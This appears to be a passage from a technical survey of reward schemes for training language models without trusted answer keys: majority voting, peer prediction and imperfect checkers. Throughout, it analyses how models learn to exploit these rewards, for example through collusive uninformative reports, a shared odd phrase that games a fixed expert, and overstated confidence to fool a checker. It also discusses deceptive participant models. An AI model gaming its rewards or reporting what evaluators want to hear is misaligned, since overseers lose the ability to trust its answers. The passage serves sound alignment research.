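Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. Its late score in medicine was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for the unmodified rubric, and false credit rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. They suspect the extra weight went to the criteria the model was learning to exploit. Reweighting changes how much each criterion counts, but it doesn't make an unsupported claim less likely to earn credit.

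## Paying for agreement when no answer key exists

A rubric only works if a judge can tell good work from bad. When no available judge can, a developer can sample several answers to the same question from the model and reward each one for agreeing with the others. The simplest formula gives 1 to each response with the most common answer in its group and 0 to the rest.

If all the responses give the same answer, each earns a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is true. This is the highest possible reward, so a model can get it by answering "0" to every question. Rewards for a model's own certainty also ignore correctness.

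When a model is rewarded for matching the majority answer in a group of its own responses, the answer with the highest expected reward is the one it already gives most often. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. In a group of three, a response with the wrong answer is in the majority unless both other responses are right, so its expected reward is 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a response with the right answer. In a group of 15, the expected rewards are 0.85 for the wrong answer and 0.31 for the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may be the most common in a small sample by chance. Larger groups reduce only the second kind of error, but in this example the right answer can win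 the vote only when that error occurs.

GRPO makes a strong majority even harder to overturn. In a group of 16 responses that splits nine to seven, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives each majority response an advantage of 0.88 and each of the others −1.13. If 15 agree, each of them gets 0.26 and the remaining response gets −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the loss of variety under majority voting to this growing penalty. When a model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, training penalizes its rare right answers most heavily.

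### Gains followed by collapse

Training on majority votes nevertheless works well at first. *TTRL* (2025) used the formula to train models on the same questions they had to answer, which is called test-time reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem. The model's accuracy on other competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. For two of the training sets, this matched the peak from training on the true answers.

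On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, which again requires a small set of problems with known answers.

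Results also depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical training. Qwen 2.5 3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Llama 3.2 3B could learn from majority votes only after training on worked-out reasoning, and it gained most when it had first been trained further on mathematical text.

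He et al. prove that if a question's majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model's probability of giving it approaches 1. This result explains the collapse better than the gains in accuracy. If training only strengthened each majority, a model's accuracy could never exceed that of its original majority votes. But in one *TTRL* experiment, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose above the 66.4% that its majority votes had achieved before training.

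### When wrong labels cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain such gains by looking at whole batches. Each update changes the weights that the model uses for every question, and at usual batch sizes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own responses. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

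In a comparison using the same responses from five models, the update that majority votes would produce pointed in the same direction as the one true answers would produce, apart from sampling noise. In the first training batch for Qwen 3 4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

Random label errors mostly make the updates smaller. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times its normal size. With 30% of labels wrong, it shrinks to 40% of that size but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by flipping labels at random. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct, and the update no longer kept its original direction.

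An experiment by Rahman and colleagues partly fits this account. They replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which differs from question to question. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

Wilson and colleagues don't claim that errors always cancel. Training on true answers still gave better majority votes in the end. They also expect problems from widely shared misconceptions and from revisiting questions, as test-time training constantly does, until the errors add up.

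Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied that setting with multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in them ever switched to another answer. When two answers start close together, luck in the first few groups largely determines which one wins. In one simulated example, the second most likely answer won 30% of the time.

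Before training, Hwang and colleagues can calculate these odds from the model's starting probabilities and from how an update to one answer changes the others. Their forecasts were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. A developer could use them to find questions where the outcome will depend on chance, though the forecasts don't show which answer is right.

Most repairs add an outside check. In *JURY-RL*, votes select a candidate answer and a formal proof determines whether it earns the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to catch popular wrong answers before their share of the vote grows. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the majority reward but blocks updates to the text of the final answer, so training changes only the reasoning before it. The paper proves that this prevents the drift towards one answer for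 every question, but the majority reward still gives full marks to a false answer that every response shares.

### Paying for predictions of other reports

Peer prediction, an idea from mechanism design, rewards a report for helping to predict the other reports rather than for matching them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for situations such as product reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer liked the product. If people's honest opinions are related, one person's opinion helps predict another's.

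A year earlier, Drazen Prelec had proposed a related method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If people predict that 20% will choose an answer and 30% do, it scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. The other answer, predicted at 80% and chosen by 70%, scores −0.13. Unpopular answers can therefore score higher than popular ones. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, so that those who hold a view expect it to be more common than those who don't.

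Both methods have to pass the Bayesian test of incentive compatibility from the first section, which requires truth to be each participant's best report when the others are truthful. This test is weaker than dominance because truth need not be the best report if the others lie. A method can also pass the test and still allow other stable arrangements, in which nobody reports truthfully and nobody gains by being the first to do so.

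### A two-type example

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two AI agents each get a private signal, H or L, which the paper calls the agent's type. In state 1, both get H. In state 0, one agent, chosen at random, gets H and the other gets L. An agent with H should therefore assign probability 2/3 to the other having H, and an agent with L should assign it probability 1.

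Each agent reports its type, and the mechanism turns the report into the matching prediction about the other agent. It then scores that prediction against the other's report with a quadratic rule, a version of the Brier score: twice the probability given to what the other reported, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The scores are:

| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
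| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is truthful. An agent with H earns 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 on average by reporting H, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by reporting L. An agent with L earns 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Reporting truthfully earns 2/9 more on average for both types, so the scheme passes.

The table also shows why truth-telling isn't a dominant strategy. If the other agent always reports H, reporting L earns 1 and reporting H earns only 7/9, whatever the agent's own type, so an agent of type H gains by lying.

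Uninformative reports can also be stable. Suppose one agent always reports H and the other always reports L. The first earns 1/9 and would earn −1 if it switched, while the second earns 1 and would earn 7/9 if it switched. Neither gains by changing its report, and the developer learns nothing about the state. The same is true if both agents ignore their signals and report H five times out of six. Either report then earns 2/3 on average, the same as truthful agents earn averaged over both types.

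If both agents always report H, each gets a reward of 7/9, which is more than they would get by reporting truthfully. This isn't stable, because either agent could gain by switching to L. But a developer who trained one model to play both agents and maximize their total reward would be training it to always report H.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that such schemes have an advantage with AI agents, because rewards cost the developer nothing and can be as large as necessary. If an agent could gain up to 1 point elsewhere by lying, multiplying the scores by 4.5 would offset that gain. But the developer has to know what each type believes about the other, and the score couldn't separate types with identical beliefs, because they would earn the same from either report.

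### Weak models as experts

For language models, nobody has a table of beliefs like this. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the probabilities from another language model, which they call the expert. Several participant models answer the same question. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

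ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where the source is the participant being scored and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If the source's answer raises the probability from 40% to 80%, it earns ln 2, or 0.69. Every participant takes both roles, and its scores add up over all the targets and experts.

The paper's first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. This improves on the two-type example, where empty agreement was profitable. Empty agreement is still stable here, but if every participant always gives the same reply and the expert expects it, reading one reply doesn't help to predict another, so everyone earns 0.

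Real models don't share all their beliefs, so a second theorem allows beliefs to differ. If everyone's priors come from the same population, the differences are limited, and there are many participants and experts, then honesty is the best strategy to within a small margin. With four possible answers, a combined limit of 2 on the variation in beliefs, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

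The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters, as the expert. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the peer scores to find better and worse answers. They trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer the high-scoring answer in 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

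This is encouraging, but the scores came from a group in which three of the four participants were honest. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model could not try different answers and adjust to their scores, which is how training usually exposes faults in a reward.

In tests without training, the peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. The ordinary judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what the source wrote, so a misleading source hurts its predictions more and scores lower.

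The method is less reliable at identifying correct answers. With a 500-million-parameter expert, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest version of a participant outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions.

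Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the comparison between honest and deceptive participants was mixed even when three of the four were deceptive, and any one participant still tended to score higher by answering honestly.

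The guarantee against empty agreement also holds only if the expert learns to expect such agreement. The scheme includes a reward for accurate predictions that could train the expert, but the experiments left the experts fixed. Suppose participants learn to end every answer with the same odd phrase. A fixed expert might give that phrase a 1% chance beforehand and a 90% chance after seeing another participant use it. The phrase would earn ln(0.90/0.01) = ln 90, or about 4.5, far more than the 0.69 for the honest answer above.

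### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that even perfect feedback during training can't guarantee an honest model, so improving the checker isn't enough. The paper considers questions whose answers the developer can't observe directly, such as whether a piece of code contains a subtle bug. An evaluator makes a best guess, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the most likely answer according to the model's own beliefs.

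Its first theorem concerns *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes one when, given the information available to the model, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose a model is 95% sure that some code has a bug, and the evaluator misses such bugs 70% of the time but never rejects working code. The evaluator will judge the code correct with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.72, so answering "correct" earns 0.72 on average, compared with 0.28 for the honest answer. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that maximizes its reward is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give.

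The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. If nothing else in the training method favours one of them, training may produce either, and they differ only on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. The argument applies to any two goals that reward the same behaviour in training, so it also covers peer prediction. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that reports what its peers are likely to say can be impossible to tell apart while the peers are honest.

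For simplicity, the proofs assume that the model gives a single answer, not a probability, and describes the world in the same terms as the developer. The first theorem also assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward and that the model responds optimally to any change in its circumstances. Real models don't always respond optimally, so the theorem describes what training pushes models towards rather than what every trained model does.

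The second theorem also shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator. Honest answering may be easier to learn, in which case training might usually produce that instead. A developer could also use information other than answers. The paper suggests feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, and experiments on whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

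### Checkers with errors a model can learn

The first theorem also applies to the formulas in the earlier sections. As with DeepSeek's self-grades, the model does best by predicting the checker's verdict, so under a proper score its best report is the probability that the checker will accept the answer.

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model that thinks its answer has a 40% chance of being right then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 41%. Errors like these do little harm, and a developer who knows the two rates can correct for them by subtracting 0.05 from the report and dividing the result by 0.9.

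Suppose the same checker accepts 80% of wrong answers that come with a long, confident derivation. The best report for such an answer rises to 86%, although the model still believes it has only a 40% chance of being correct. Under RLCR, which adds the Brier score to correctness, the expected reward for the best report is the square of the chance of acceptance. Switching to the long style raises that expected reward from 0.17 to 0.74, so the formula rewards the model for both writing in that style and overstating its confidence.

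The checker's average error rate can hide a much higher error rate on one style of answer. If one wrong answer in 20 has the long style before training, the checker accepts fewer than 9% of wrong answers overall. That figure rises towards 80% as training makes the style more common. A developer therefore has to compare the checker with trusted labels separately for each style of answer, and repeat the comparison on the model's new answers during training.
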